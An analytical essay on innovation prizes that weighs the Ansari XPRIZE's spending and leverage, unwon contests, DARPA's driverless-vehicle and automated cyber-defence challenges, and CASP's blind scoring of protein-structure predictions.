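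The calculation is uncertain because published totals for this contest vary widely. A speaker quoted in Scientific American said that everyone together spent a little over $60 million. In 2004, *Science* cited an estimate from Diamandis of $100 million to $400 million, and Schroeder's report that year gave close to $400 million. Diamandis told Congress in 2006 that the total was over $100 million, and Schroeder's later thesis uses a figure near $100 million.

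| Source of the total | Total spending | Leverage | Implied value of a win | Value beyond the purse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific American | $60 million | 6 | $62 million | $52 million |
| Diamandis, 2006 | $100 million | 10 | $104 million | $94 million |
| Schroeder, 2004 | $400 million | 40 | $416 million | $406 million |

The highest figure deserves the least weight, since Diamandis later gave a much lower one, as did Schroeder. But the lower totals may be incomplete. In Route Fifty's *Want to Solve Society's Most Urgent Problems?* (2020), Kay notes that evaluators sometimes miss volunteers, part-time work and indirect investment. An engineer who volunteers on weekends for three years may cost the team nothing, but the work still uses skilled labour.

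Kudymowa, Tsai and Hird (2022), in *How effective are prizes at spurring innovation?*, collected leverage estimates for several other prizes, which range from 2 to 50. They did not check the figures and suspected that people had calculated them in different ways. The details support this:

- The estimate for the Lunar Lander Challenge is 10, based on $20 million of spending by all the teams and a $2 million purse.
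- NASA's Centennial Challenges, a series of prizes that included the Lunar Lander contest, appear in the list because a purse covers about a third of what it takes to win. That is a ratio of about 3, but it describes the winner's costs, not those of the whole field.
- The Shell Springboard Prize has an estimated return of between 200% and 900%, but this compares the entrants' spending with the full cost of the competition.
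- The highest estimate, 50, is for DARPA's Grand Challenge and comes from Schroeder's 2004 report. It implies that teams spent about $50 million on a contest with a $1 million purse.

The ratio of team spending to sponsor spending depends heavily on whether the denominator is the purse or what the sponsor actually spent. DARPA spent nearly $11 million organising its first race and paid no purse, because nobody finished. If the teams did spend $50 million, they spent between four and five dollars for each dollar DARPA spent. For the Ansari prize, using the sponsor's actual spending raises the ratio instead of lowering it. The foundation paid $5 million for insurance that covered the $10 million purse, so on a total of $100 million in team spending, it got 20 dollars for each dollar of premium, before counting its running costs.

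Kudymowa and colleagues guess, with 80% confidence, that large inducement prizes typically have a leverage of between 2 and 10. They add that researchers may be less likely to study unsuccessful prizes, which would make the published estimates too high. Some leverage is deliberate. Kay reports that some experts advise setting the purse at a quarter to a third of the expected cost of reaching the goal. A winner who spends the expected amount would then spend three to four times the purse, not counting what the losers spend.

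### How much of that was for recognition

Even if the total of $100 million is right, recognition does not account for all of the $94 million beyond the purse. The simple formula assumes equal teams, but Mojave spent about $30 million and the other 25 averaged $2.8 million. If the formula lets the value of a win differ between teams, Mojave behaved as if winning was worth $143 million, and a typical rival as if it was worth about $103 million.

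The figure for the rivals is hard to believe. In this model, any team that values a win at less than the field's total spending does best to spend nothing, so even a small group of volunteers would have to have valued winning at over $100 million. More likely, many entrants enjoyed the work, hoped to benefit from taking part, or misjudged their chances. Schirg and Lettl (2013), in *Winning by Losing*, similarly observe that entering such a contest appears economically irrational when judged only by the purse and the cost of winning it.

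Overconfidence could account for much of the spending. In Santos-Pinto and Sekeris's model of the contest, if each of the 26 teams thought its own effort counted double, a win worth $56 million would be enough to explain $100 million of spending. The value of winning beyond the $10 million purse then falls from $94 million to $46 million. Overconfidence cannot explain all of the spending, because in the same model 26 teams competing only for the purse would spend at most $65 million, however overconfident they were. Nobody measured how confident the teams were, so the size of the correction is unknown.

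Wealthy backers make the total harder to interpret. Allen's $30 million was almost a third of the middle estimate and half of the lowest. Kudymowa and colleagues quote Thomas Kalil, who wrote about prize policy in 2006, as saying that rich people will spend tens of millions of dollars to be associated with a potentially historic achievement. That motive is close to a desire for esteem, and Allen may have shared it, but we can infer little about the other teams from one man's spending. Kalil also thought that most areas of science and technology were unlikely to attract this kind of interest, so a sponsor with a less glamorous goal should not expect the same leverage.

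Expected income from sales is a separate motive from recognition. Diamandis hoped that the winner would commercialise its craft and make "a ton of money". Branson announced his deal with Mojave shortly before the first prize flight, so Mojave did not have to win the contest to get it. The publicity surely helped, but Virgin was buying a working technology. Schroeder reports that many losing teams also planned to stay in business after the contest.

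If total spending was $100 million, then $94 million is better treated as an upper limit on the value of recognition than as an estimate. The contest can't show how much teams would have spent for publicity alone, because every team was also competing for the purse.

### Contests that nobody won

Citing Lindbergh and SpaceShipOne as evidence for prizes leaves out the contests that nobody won. In 1997 two space organisations offered the CATS Prize, $250,000 for launching a two-kilogram payload to an altitude of 200 km. It expired in November 2000 without a winner, and few people now mention it. Schroeder says its entrants' efforts can be thought of as free research, but the entrants still had to pay for them.

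The Google Lunar XPRIZE was a much larger failure. It offered $30 million in prizes, mainly for the first private team to land a rover on the Moon, and ended in 2018 because no team could launch before the deadline. Kay writes that the open rules attracted some teams that probably lacked the skills for a lunar mission, and that the 2008 financial crisis made it harder for them to raise money. The purse may also have been too small. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, then director of the Congressional Budget Office, had warned a House subcommittee in 2004 that prizes must be very large if the goal is risky and expensive.

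Some of the teams reached space later. SpaceIL, an Israeli non-profit that relied largely on donors, sent a lander to the Moon in 2019, but it crashed. The Japanese company ispace, which had run another team, lost landers in 2023 and 2025. Astrobotic, an American company that had left the contest before it ended, launched a lander in 2024 with NASA as a major customer, but a propellant leak prevented a landing.

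An unwon prize can therefore have lasting effects, since some of these organisations might not have formed without it. But the prize can't be credited with everything its former entrants did, because donors and NASA paid for much of the later work and might have funded lunar landers anyway.

Survivorship bias also affects the research. Kay's 2011 report covers the Ansari contest, the Lunar Lander Challenge and DARPA's vehicle races, all widely regarded as successful. His book, *Technological Innovation and Prize Incentives*, adds the Google Lunar contest, which he studied while it was still running. A sponsor considering a new prize needs to know how such contests usually turn out, including those that attracted few entrants and then disappeared.

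### Larger purses and larger claims

XPRIZE now runs contests with about ten times the Ansari purse. In April 2025 it gave the $50 million grand prize in its $100 million Carbon Removal contest to Mati Carbon, which spreads crushed basalt on farmland to remove carbon dioxide from the air. Elon Musk's foundation paid for the contest. Finalists had to remove at least 1,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide in a year, so the judges assessed a working operation rather than a single demonstration. Companies in this field can also sell carbon credits, and some would have existed without the prize.

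In August 2026, according to XPRIZE's *News + Insights*, 20 finalist teams advanced in the $101 million Healthspan contest, which seeks ways to keep people healthy as they age. Ten finalist teams won $1 million awards. A $119 million contest on desalinating seawater reached its semifinals in May. Interim awards like Healthspan's help with the problem Bhushan's dropouts faced, because a promising team gets cash before it finishes. These awards also move some of the risk of failure back to the sponsor, as a grant does.

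These larger purses may change who enters and why. The Ansari organisers kept their purse down to avoid attracting large aerospace companies. A $50 million prize could repay a substantial investment on its own, so entrants may find it worthwhile even if they care less about recognition. Lower leverage in these contests would not necessarily mean that they had worked less well.

XPRIZE makes much broader claims for its contests as a whole in a 2026 press release, *From Competition to Impact*, which puts their social and economic impact at more than $31 billion. It also says that teams in the XPRIZE alumni network raised $2.6 billion in 2025 alone and have produced 4,662 patents. The press release does not explain how XPRIZE calculated the $31 billion. The money that former entrants raise is a poor measure of a contest's effect, because contests attract and select promising teams, some of which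 would have found investors anyway.

Independent evidence is scarce. Kudymowa and colleagues cite a 2021 dissertation by Sigurdson, who found no rigorous quantitative study of how modern large prizes affect innovation beyond the immediate solution. Challenge Works say this is partly because organisers tailor each prize to its problem, which makes prizes hard to compare. They add that other kinds of support for innovation are hard to evaluate for many of the same reasons.

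XPRIZE could measure part of its effect by following the teams that narrowly missed selection. If the judges scored 40 Healthspan teams and chose the top 20, the teams ranked 21st to 25th should be much like those ranked 16th to 20th. If the selected teams later attracted more investment or got better results, that would suggest that selection had helped. To separate the effect of recognition from that of the money, XPRIZE would also need some teams that became finalists without being paid, and the Healthspan contest may provide these.

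That comparison would still miss the effect of announcing the prize, because the announcement influenced both groups. To measure that effect, a sponsor could list perhaps 20 problems equally suited to a prize, offer prizes for ten chosen at random, and track research on all 20 from before the announcement. Evaluators would also have to count the work that scientists abandoned to enter. XPRIZE's alumni network covers only 27 competitions over three decades, on subjects as different as spaceflight and ageing, so a sponsor would probably have to run such a trial with much smaller prizes.

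## Public trials that build a field: DARPA's challenges

XPRIZE usually runs one contest on a subject and then moves on, but DARPA held three for driverless vehicles between March 2004 and November 2007, and later two for software that finds and repairs security flaws. Repeating a similar task let DARPA see how far the field had come, and let teams return with what they and others had learned. The armed forces might also buy what the entrants built, an attraction few prize sponsors can offer.

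### Two races in the desert

Congress wanted a third of the armed forces' ground combat vehicles to be unmanned by 2015, and DARPA responded with the Grand Challenge, according to R&D World. It offered $1 million for the fastest vehicle to drive itself along a 142-mile route through the Mojave Desert in under ten hours. Fifteen vehicles tried in March 2004. One crashed into a fence, and another went into reverse when it encountered sagebrush. Carnegie Mellon University's vehicle went farthest, covering about seven and a half miles before it took a hairpin bend too fast.

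DARPA announced a second race the day after the first (DARPA, 2014) and later doubled the prize money. DARPA (2006) reported 195 applications for the 2005 race, up from 106 for the first. Only 35 of the 195 came from returning teams. The first race's failure evidently didn't deter entrants, and it may have encouraged newcomers by showing that the most experienced teams had no great lead. Stanford University, which won in 2005, formed its team four months after the first race.

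DARPA could allow only 25 vehicles on the route, so it chose them in stages:

1. Teams sent a five-minute video of their vehicle. DARPA received 136.
2. Staff visited 118 teams and watched each vehicle make three runs over a 200-metre course with turns and obstacles.
3. The best 43 spent eight days at a California speedway, on a 2.5-mile course that included a tunnel where vehicles lost their satellite signal.
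4. The best 23 went on to the race.

These stages gave weaker teams a reason to improve before the race. Princeton's vehicle hit several trash cans at its first site visit in May. DARPA named the team an alternate and came back in August, when the vehicle drove flawlessly, according to Princeton University's *2005 Grand Challenge*. In the race it covered ten miles, farther than any vehicle had gone in the 2004 race.

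DARPA revealed the exact route only two hours before each team's start and had kept the surrounding area closed since July. A team could not win by rehearsing the course, so a good result was evidence that the vehicle could handle unfamiliar ground.

Five vehicles completed the 132 miles. Stanford's Stanley finished in 6 hours 53 minutes, about 11 minutes faster than the next vehicle. The fifth, a large truck called TerraMax, stopped for the night and finished outside the ten-hour limit. By DARPA's count, all but one of the 23 vehicles went farther than the best vehicle of 2004. The routes were different, so the distances don't measure progress exactly, but the change in route is unlikely to explain such a large improvement.

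The main advance was in software. DARPA judged that every vehicle in the 2005 race was mechanically able to finish. Stanley was an ordinary Volkswagen with some protective plating, five laser range finders, a camera, radar and six computers in the boot. The lasers could measure only the ground fairly close to the car, which wasn't far enough ahead for driving fast. The software therefore recorded how safe ground nearby looked in the camera image and searched the image for similar ground farther ahead. It kept updating this comparison so that it could adjust when the road surface changed. The team had a complete working system by December 2004 and spent the remaining ten months testing it in the desert.

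DARPA credited the competition for the rapid improvement. But it was writing to Congress when its authority to award prizes was due to expire in 2007, so it had reason to present the race as a success. Kay notes that the contests were only a small share of DARPA's research on driverless vehicles, and teams could draw on the rest of that research. Still, the second race probably did speed up progress. It gave teams a deadline for building a complete working vehicle, and DARPA published each team's technical paper so that others could learn from it.

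The Google Lunar XPRIZE also ended without a winner, but it would have been harder to repeat than a desert race. A desert race takes a day, and a team that crashes can often repair its car. DARPA spent $7.8 million running the 2005 event, nearly four times the prize money, so a sponsor who plans to repeat a contest should budget more for running it than for the prize.

### The Urban Challenge and the self-driving industry

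DARPA moved the third contest, in 2007, to a mock town on a disused air base in California. Vehicles had to drive about 60 miles in under six hours, obey traffic laws, and deal with one another and with human-driven cars.

| | 2004 | 2005 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purse | $1 million | $2 million | $2 million, $1 million and $500,000 |
| Applicants | 106 | 195 | 89 |
| Vehicles in the final | 15 | 23 | 11 |
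| Vehicles that finished | 0 | 5 | 6 |

Carnegie Mellon won, followed by Stanford and Virginia Tech. Several participants went on to help build the self-driving industry. Sebastian Thrun, who led the Stanford team, in 2009 started Google's driverless-car project, which later became Waymo. Chris Urmson, the technical leader of Carnegie Mellon's 2007 team, joined him there and later co-founded Aurora, which makes self-driving trucks. Bryan Salesky, who ran that team's software, co-founded Argo AI, which closed in 2022.

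Team DAD, which finished twelfth in 2005, built one of the most useful inventions, a rotating sensor with 64 lasers that could scan in every direction quickly enough for a moving car. The company behind the team, Velodyne, began selling the sensor, and most of the vehicles that finished in 2007 carried one. Team DAD won no money in 2005, but at the race it had shown its product to the people most likely to buy it.

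Thrun and Urmson were already working in robotics, and a technology company might have hired them without any contest. But in 2009 few people had made a car drive itself through traffic, and Google could identify them from the results of the Urban Challenge. Much of a good performance's value as a signal of skill therefore went to individual engineers, who kept it when they left their universities. A sponsor who tracked only the winning teams would miss this effect.

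### Collaboration after the race

Careers like Thrun's are conspicuous because they went well. Sigurdson (2021) looked for effects in the publications of more than 1,600 scientists, some of them university researchers who had taken part in the 2005 race and the rest similar researchers who had not. He compared how much each group changed from before the race to after it, so that fixed differences between the groups would cancel out. If participants went from 10 coauthors a year to 17, for example, and the others from 10 to 13, he would attribute the extra four to the race.

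Over the following ten years, participants had 31% more distinct coauthors a year than the comparison group, or about four more people. They also worked more with researchers from other disciplines. The effect was strongest at prestigious universities.

Participants also published about two more papers a year than the comparison group, which published about five. These extra papers, 40% more, may explain the extra coauthors, with no change in how many people worked on each paper.

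DARPA's liaison to the Marine Corps said the first race had "created a community of innovators". But Sigurdson found that the extra coauthors were mostly not other contestants, which suggests a different explanation for the wider networks. Building a driverless car requires several kinds of expertise, so the work may have taught people to collaborate across disciplines. Participants may also have become better known, which would help them attract students, grants and partners. The publication data cannot separate these explanations.

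Researchers also chose whether to enter, and the race might have attracted people who would have gained coauthors anyway, such as a professor about to expand a laboratory. Sigurdson checked for this by comparing entrants only with researchers who had seemed just as likely to enter, and by leaving out the most successful teams. The results were broadly similar, but neither check can account for plans that don't appear in a publication record. Investment in self-driving cars also surged during the same ten years, which would have helped researchers in that field more than other roboticists, whether or not they had raced.

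More coauthors do not necessarily mean more innovation. In a second study, Sigurdson came closer to measuring innovation. He tracked citations to papers that were published before DARPA announced the prize and that participants cited when they described their vehicles in a journal's special issue. After the race, citations to these papers rose by 18% compared with those to other robotics papers, although the estimate was very uncertain. This is some evidence that the race showed researchers which existing methods worked, but it doesn't establish that they invented more as a result.

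### Scoring machines that repair software

In 2016 DARPA held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge, in which seven computer systems searched programs for security flaws and repaired them without human help. Each system looked after its own copies of the same programs. In every round, the referee gave each system a score for each program by multiplying three numbers:

- Availability, from 0 to 1, measured whether the program still did its job at a reasonable speed.
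- Security was 2 if no rival had proved a flaw in the system's copy, and 1 if a rival had.
- Evaluation, from 1 to 2, rose with the number of rivals in whose copies the system had proved a flaw.

Suppose a system has proved no flaws against its rivals, so its evaluation is 1. If it leaves a flawed program alone and a rival proves the flaw, it scores 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. A repair that keeps the program running normally scores 1 × 2 × 1 = 2. But a repair that slows the program so much that availability falls to 0.4 scores 0.4 × 2 × 1 = 0.8, which is worse than doing nothing. DARPA thus built into the score its requirement that a repair leave the software usable, whereas Parliament had a similar requirement, that a longitude method be practicable, but didn't say how to measure it.

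Mayhem, built by the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, came first and won $2 million. DARPA (2016) called the event the world's first all-machine hacking tournament. The DEF CON security conference then invited Mayhem to compete against human teams in its annual contest, where Mayhem came last. DARPA's final showed that a machine could do the whole job unaided, but not that it could do so on the software people actually use, because DARPA had commissioned the programs specially and ran them on a simplified operating system.

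### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA addressed that gap with the AI Cyber Challenge, which it announced in 2023 and ran with ARPA-H, the US government's health research agency. Teams built systems that used large language models to find and repair flaws in real open-source software. UIDP's *Eyes on the Prize* (2024) put the total prize money at nearly $30 million. DARPA awarded $2 million to each of the seven finalists (DARPA, 2024) and split another $8.5 million among the top three a year later.

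More money thus went to reaching the final than to winning it. Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, won $4 million in the final, or $6 million with its semifinal award. The runner-up, a New York security company, Trail of Bits, won $3 million in the final. Its total also came to $6 million, including its $2 million semifinal award and an earlier $1 million award from DARPA (Trail of Bits, 2025). A team that won nothing in the final still kept its $2 million from the semifinal. This makes it easier for a small company to take part, but it also means DARPA bore much more of the risk than Orteig did.

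The organisers planted flaws in the software so that they could score the entries against known answers. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the seven systems between them found 54 of 63 planted flaws (86%) and repaired 43 (68%), up from 37% and 25% in the semifinal. DARPA had first announced 70 planted flaws, which would have made the share found 77%, but later corrected its count to 63.

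These percentages are for all the systems combined, and each system on its own may have done worse. The improvement over the year is also hard to credit to the teams alone, because AI companies released better language models between the two rounds, and a system could have improved just by switching to a newer one. DARPA could measure how much the teams' own work added by running the semifinal systems on the final's tasks with the newer models.

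The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and the teams supplied repairs for 11 of them. According to CyberScoop, all 11 were in programs written in Java, and the systems repaired none of the six in C. On the planted flaws, the systems had done about equally well in both languages. The numbers are small, but they suggest that scores on planted flaws may overstate what a system can do with some kinds of real software.

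DARPA put the average cost of a task at $152 and compared this with the hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars that companies pay outsiders for reporting a flaw. The comparison makes the machines look cheaper than they are because it leaves out two years of development. But development is a one-time cost, and a system that anyone can copy may eventually spread that cost over many users.

Frontier labs took part as suppliers rather than competitors. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each gave technical help and $350,000 in model credits, or $50,000 per finalist. The credits totaled $1.05 million, about an eighth of the final purse, and cost the companies less than their list price. The labs could expect publicity and future customers in return. None of them risked losing to a rival in public, so their participation is weak evidence that they would enter a contest themselves.

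### What became of the winning systems

DARPA required all seven finalists to release their systems as open source, and four did so on the day of the results. Open release makes it easier for hospitals and utilities to use the work. A team that must give its system away can earn less from selling it, but can still charge for the expertise to run it. Even so, representatives of the top three told CyberScoop that they would put most of the prize money into further research or look for ways to commercialise the technology. Trail of Bits used its announcement of second place to invite software owners to get in touch.

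Releasing a system does not guarantee that anyone will use it. DARPA and ARPA-H set aside another $1.4 million for the finalists. To get a share, a team must show that it has deployed its technology in critical infrastructure, according to The Record's *AI Cyber Challenge winners at DEF CON 2025*. Team Atlanta has since started OSS-CRS, a project with the Linux Foundation and the Open Source Security Foundation to adapt such systems for use outside the contest, according to Georgia Tech's *From Competition to Community*. The need for a new project suggests that the contest versions were not ready for ordinary users. The better measure of success will be how many flaws the systems repair in software people depend on, but the public record so far consists mostly of plans and releases.

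### Grants, cash, publicity and contracts

The vehicle contests offer some evidence on what drew entrants, because DARPA changed the rewards between them. In 2005 teams could not charge their expenses to a government contract. For 2007, Kay reports, DARPA set aside $12 million to support 11 qualified teams, each of which could receive up to $1 million depending on performance. The grants helped some of the smaller teams stay in the contest. Five of the six vehicles that finished in 2007 came from teams with grants, and the sixth came from a group led by the University of Pennsylvania. But DARPA had picked the teams with the best proposals, so many of them might have done well without grants.

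Applications fell by more than half between 2005 and 2007, even though DARPA offered more prize money as well as the grants. The harder task probably discouraged people.

*R&D, DARPA style* (Kash, 2007) reports that the 2007 contest also lost its cash prizes until defence officials found a way to restore them. Kay adds that DARPA's managers had considered a reward other than money. Records of how much work the teams did before and after the cash came back would allow a rare test of what prize money adds. The results would need careful interpretation, since some teams had grants and others may have expected DARPA to find the money.

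Stanford made a profit on paper. According to Tweney's *Eyes on the Prize*, Thrun estimated that the winning project cost about $500,000, a quarter of the purse. But a team spending that much needed a one-in-four chance of winning to expect to break even on the prize money alone, and when Stanford began, no vehicle had gone eight miles in DARPA's challenge. The estimate may also leave out much of the help Stanford received. The team had about 50 members, Volkswagen's researchers worked on the car, and a venture capital firm handled publicity and fundraising.

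The prospect of a defence contract can hardly have attracted some entrants. About 40 students from Palos Verdes High School in California entered a donated Acura in 2004. It missed a turn near the start and hit a barrier, but the students were soon planning their return, according to *Robots on a Rocky Road* (Science News Explores). They reached the qualifying event in 2005 but not the race. Staff of a family insurance company in Louisiana led the team that came fourth that year. These teams may have wanted admiration, or just to find out whether they could do it. In a statement from DARPA (2020) about a contest for robots in caves, a DARPA manager spoke of competitors' "pride and prize money".

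Contracts mattered more to firms like Oshkosh Truck, which built TerraMax and already had the army as its main customer. For such firms, the contest was a sales demonstration. TerraMax missed the time limit in the 2005 race and won nothing, but the people who decide what the army buys had seen it finish, and DARPA displayed all five finishers in the Pentagon courtyard. Three months after the race, Oshkosh demonstrated the same technology on one of its military trucks.

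In 2020 the Defense Department also gave ForAllSecure a contract worth up to $45 million, more than 20 times its prize, to use Mayhem on military software. The company had kept developing Mayhem in the four years since the contest, so the win was only one reason for the contract.

DARPA cannot promise such contracts, because it pays for research while the armed services choose what to buy. The services did not make a third of their ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015, and the largest investments in driverless cars came from civilian companies. An entrant who joined in 2004 hoping for military orders would mostly have been disappointed. The prospect of orders may still have attracted firms, since they had to decide whether to enter before anyone knew how few would come.

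The rules also protected the government's interests as a buyer. Entrants kept ownership of their inventions while DARPA kept a licence to use them, according to a comparison in the National Academies' *Innovation Inducement Prizes at the National Science Foundation* (2007). The licence was non-exclusive, so teams could still sell to carmakers and others. CSET's *Federal Prize Competitions* recommends that agencies work with offices such as the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit to make it easier to buy what contests produce. A private sponsor could similarly sign up buyers before it announces a prize. Without them, it would probably attract universities and enthusiasts more easily than established firms, which need a reason to take engineers off paid work.

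## Blind scoring without a purse: CASP

DARPA's entrants could hope for cash, grants or military orders. CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, offers none of these, yet more than 100 research groups take part in each round. It has tested methods for predicting the shapes of proteins every two years since 1994. It works like a best-by-deadline contest with a public ranking, though its organisers call it an experiment. DeepMind won in 2018 and 2020, when it already had Google's funding and an ordinary cash prize would have mattered little to it.

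### The protein-structure problem

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can easily find the order of the amino acids, but finding the shape by experiment can take years. In the oldest method, they grow a crystal of the protein, expose it to X-rays and work out the positions of the atoms from the resulting pattern. John Moult, who co-founded CASP, says in Chen's *How Science Competitions Fuel Biology Breakthroughs* that this work gives either the answer or nothing. A program that could compute the shape from the order of the amino acids would save much of the effort.

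Protein structure prediction suits a contest because experiments eventually provide an answer to check each prediction against. But researchers who test a program on published structures may adjust it, even unintentionally, until it reproduces answers they already know. Moult and his colleagues wanted a test that prevented this.

### How a round works

1. Laboratories that expect to finish a structure soon offer it as a target. They must keep it out of papers, preprints and conference materials until the entrants have finished.
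2. The organisers publish the amino-acid sequence. Entrants typically have three weeks to submit a predicted structure, according to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*.
3. Independent assessors compare the predictions with the experimental structure. They see each group's number but not its name.
4. The assessors learn the names at a meeting in the autumn, on the timetable that the organiser Andriy Kryshtafovych presented in 2024. The public sees the results around the time of a conference in December.

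The assessment is blind on both sides, so entrants cannot look up the answer and assessors cannot favour a group they admire. The rules in the Protein Structure Prediction Center's *CASP17* (2026) also bar assessors from competing in the part they judge, which would have kept Maskelyne from testing Harrison's watch. Entrants may not contact assessors directly.

Successful groups may be invited to speak at the conference, but only if they have submitted a description of their method. The laboratories that supply structures also work without pay. The Protein Structure Prediction Center's *CASP17 call for targets* offers them co-authorship of a paper. It reports 1,300 targets over the first sixteen rounds.

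### The main score

CASP's main score is the global distance test total score (GDT_TS). Software lays the predicted structure over the experimental one and checks one carbon atom in each amino acid. It finds the percentage of these atoms that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions, then averages the four percentages. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and the checked atoms in neighbouring amino acids are about 3.8 ångströms apart.

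The table scores three imaginary predictions for a protein of 100 amino acids.

| Atoms close to their true position | Prediction A | Prediction B | Prediction C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 1 ångström | 60 | 50 | 0 |
| Within 2 ångströms | 80 | 50 | 0 |
| Within 4 ångströms | 90 | 50 | 100 |
| Within 8 ångströms | 98 | 50 | 100 |
| GDT_TS | 82 | 50 | 50 |

Prediction B has half the protein exactly right and the rest far from its true position, which can happen when a program gets both halves right but joins them at the wrong angle. Prediction C has the whole chain roughly right but no part exactly right. The two score the same, although a biologist interested in the correct half of B would find it much more useful. Assessors can partly fix this by scoring the halves of a large protein separately.

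They can also use a stricter version of the score with limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms, which *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* describes. If the correct half of B is accurate to within 0.5 ångströms, B still scores 50, but C falls to 25.

### From slow progress to AlphaFold

According to *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy*, predictions improved slowly from the mid-1990s to 2016, mostly for moderately difficult proteins, and the hardest remained out of reach. DeepMind first entered in 2018, with a program called AlphaFold, and won. That was also the first round in which entrants got the overall fold of most proteins right.

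In 2020 its successor, AlphaFold2, achieved a median GDT_TS of 92.4. A score of 92 could mean that 80% of the atoms were within 1 ångström, 93% within 2, 97% within 4 and 98% within 8. This is about as close as two experiments on the same protein might come. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* reports that on the hardest targets AlphaFold2 usually scored above 80, while the next best predictions were below 60.

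The official ranking made the lead look even larger. *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates* gives AlphaFold2 a total of 244.0 and the runner-up, David Baker's group, 92.1. These totals add up how far each group scored above the average on each target, measured in standard deviations (a measure of how widely the scores are spread), so they don't mean that AlphaFold2 was more than twice as accurate. Scoring two standard deviations above the average takes 30 extra points when the standard deviation is 15, but only 2 when it is 1. Such a ranking shows who did best, but a sponsor who wants to know how much the field has improved should look at the underlying scores.

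AlphaFold2's results were so good that the assessors suspected cheating. At an online meeting in August 2020, when they knew AlphaFold2 only as group 427, the assessor Nick Grishin said that the group was either close to solving the problem or had cheated somehow. A laboratory represented at the meeting then offered a protein from a microbe's membrane. The laboratory had X-ray measurements of the protein but had not managed to turn them into a structure, so no group could have copied the answer. AlphaFold2's prediction scored about 80, and the next best scored about 55.

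Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold2.

### Why groups take part

Chen credits the "sheer clout" of a high score. Some of that clout comes from the score's value as a signal to employers and funders. The organisers planned a job fair for the 2024 conference, where a good result could help a young scientist find a post. A university group can also cite its rank when it applies for a grant. In earlier years, top entrants could win fellowships to attend the conference, but the organisers were short of money and did not expect to award any in 2024.

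Many groups stop their other research for months to prepare for CASP, which shows that people will do far more without a purse than edit an encyclopedia or log in to a website. But most of these researchers already had salaries and grants to work on protein structure. CASP only had to persuade them to submit their methods to a common test, which is much easier than persuading someone to pay for a spacecraft.

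The ranking mattered to the academics who lost. After the 2018 round, Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist then at Harvard, wrote on his blog that university researchers were uneasy about being outperformed by a newcomer.

DeepMind's reasons are harder to establish. Moult told Randolph, in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* (2026), that the company chose protein structure because it could clearly tell whether it had succeeded, and "not only show the world but genuinely show themselves". Moult is an outsider to the company, and as a founder of CASP he may like this explanation. But it is plausible, and it adds a motive other than money or recognition. A team that has worked on a problem for years may want to know how good its method is even if nobody else finds out.

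DeepMind could expect commercial benefits too. It later launched a drug-discovery company, Isomorphic Labs, to build on AlphaFold, and a famous result helps any AI company recruit. CASP is therefore good evidence that a rich company will compete without prize money, but it cannot show that esteem alone was enough. Organisers could learn more by letting entrants choose, before they see their scores, whether to have their names published, since teams that chose anonymity would probably be entering to have their methods tested.

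### Did CASP cause the advance?

CASP had run for twelve rounds before DeepMind entered, and no entrant had solved the hardest proteins, so a trusted contest was not enough by itself. AlphaFold2 also needed training examples, which came from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that now holds more than 200,000 structures. Rutgers' *As the Protein Data Bank Thrives, Its Funding Is Renewed* puts one round of US federal funding for the archive's core operations at $49.4 million. Spread over ten years, that would still be nearly eight times CASP's yearly federal grant, and it excludes what laboratories spent determining the structures.

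In 2022, CASP added RNA, a molecule related to DNA that also folds into complicated shapes, with the same kind of schedule and blind scoring it used for proteins. In CASP16 (2024), deep learning did no better on RNA than older methods, and almost every prediction was poor unless a similar structure was already known. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2026), in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, think the most likely reason is that the archive contains far fewer RNA structures than protein structures. RNA may also be inherently harder to predict, and two rounds are not many. Still, the comparison with proteins suggests that a good contest cannot make up for a shortage of data.

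DeepMind also built on earlier scientific work. When two amino acids touch, a mutation in one often goes with a mutation in the other, so comparing related proteins across species shows which parts of the chain are probably close together. Academic groups had used this idea at CASP before AlphaFold2, and several also improved considerably in 2020. NIGMS, the US health research institute that funded CASP, says AlphaFold's developers also took some inspiration from players of Foldit, an online protein-folding game. DeepMind then gave the problem a full-time team and Google's computing power, resources that few university groups could match.

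CASP itself contributed partly by exposing methods that did not work. Moult says that without clear results, researchers would have spent years on enthusiasms that turned out to be "duds". The fixed schedule also gave everyone a deadline for producing a working method, and DeepMind could see from earlier rounds how far the best academic methods had got.

CASP probably mattered most because it made AlphaFold2's results credible. DeepMind could have tested AlphaFold2 privately by training it on structures published before a certain date and scoring it on later ones. But outsiders would have had to trust that DeepMind had run the test honestly, and even the assessors of a blind test wondered at first whether group 427 had cheated. Biologists would have taken longer to believe the same scores if they had appeared only in a company announcement.

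With so much public data and rapid progress in deep learning, somebody would probably have made a similar advance without CASP, though perhaps some years later. If Moult is right about why DeepMind picked the problem, the contest's main effect was to bring in a capable newcomer earlier. That is still a large return on a small budget, but it depended on an archive that others had spent decades filling.

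### Tuning to the test

Entrants who care about their rank will work on whatever raises the score. GDT_TS mainly measures the protein's backbone, as *Recent Progress of Protein Tertiary Structure Prediction* notes, so it gives entrants little reason to get the side chains right. Side chains stick out from the backbone, and drugs often bind to them.

The choice of threshold can also decide whether a method seems to have solved a problem. Specialists usually count a prediction of how a drug-like molecule sits in a protein as a success if its average error is at most 2.5 ångströms. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think a chemist deciding what to make next would want an error of about 1 ångström. DeepMind's AlphaFold3 (2024) had a median error of just over 1 ångström in CASP16, so about half its predictions would fail the stricter standard.

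CASP lets assessors add new measures each round, which makes it harder to tune a method to one score. Where possible, they also apply the old measures to show what difference the change makes. CASP can probably revise its criteria with less conflict than Harrison's judges did, because no £20,000 prize depends on them.

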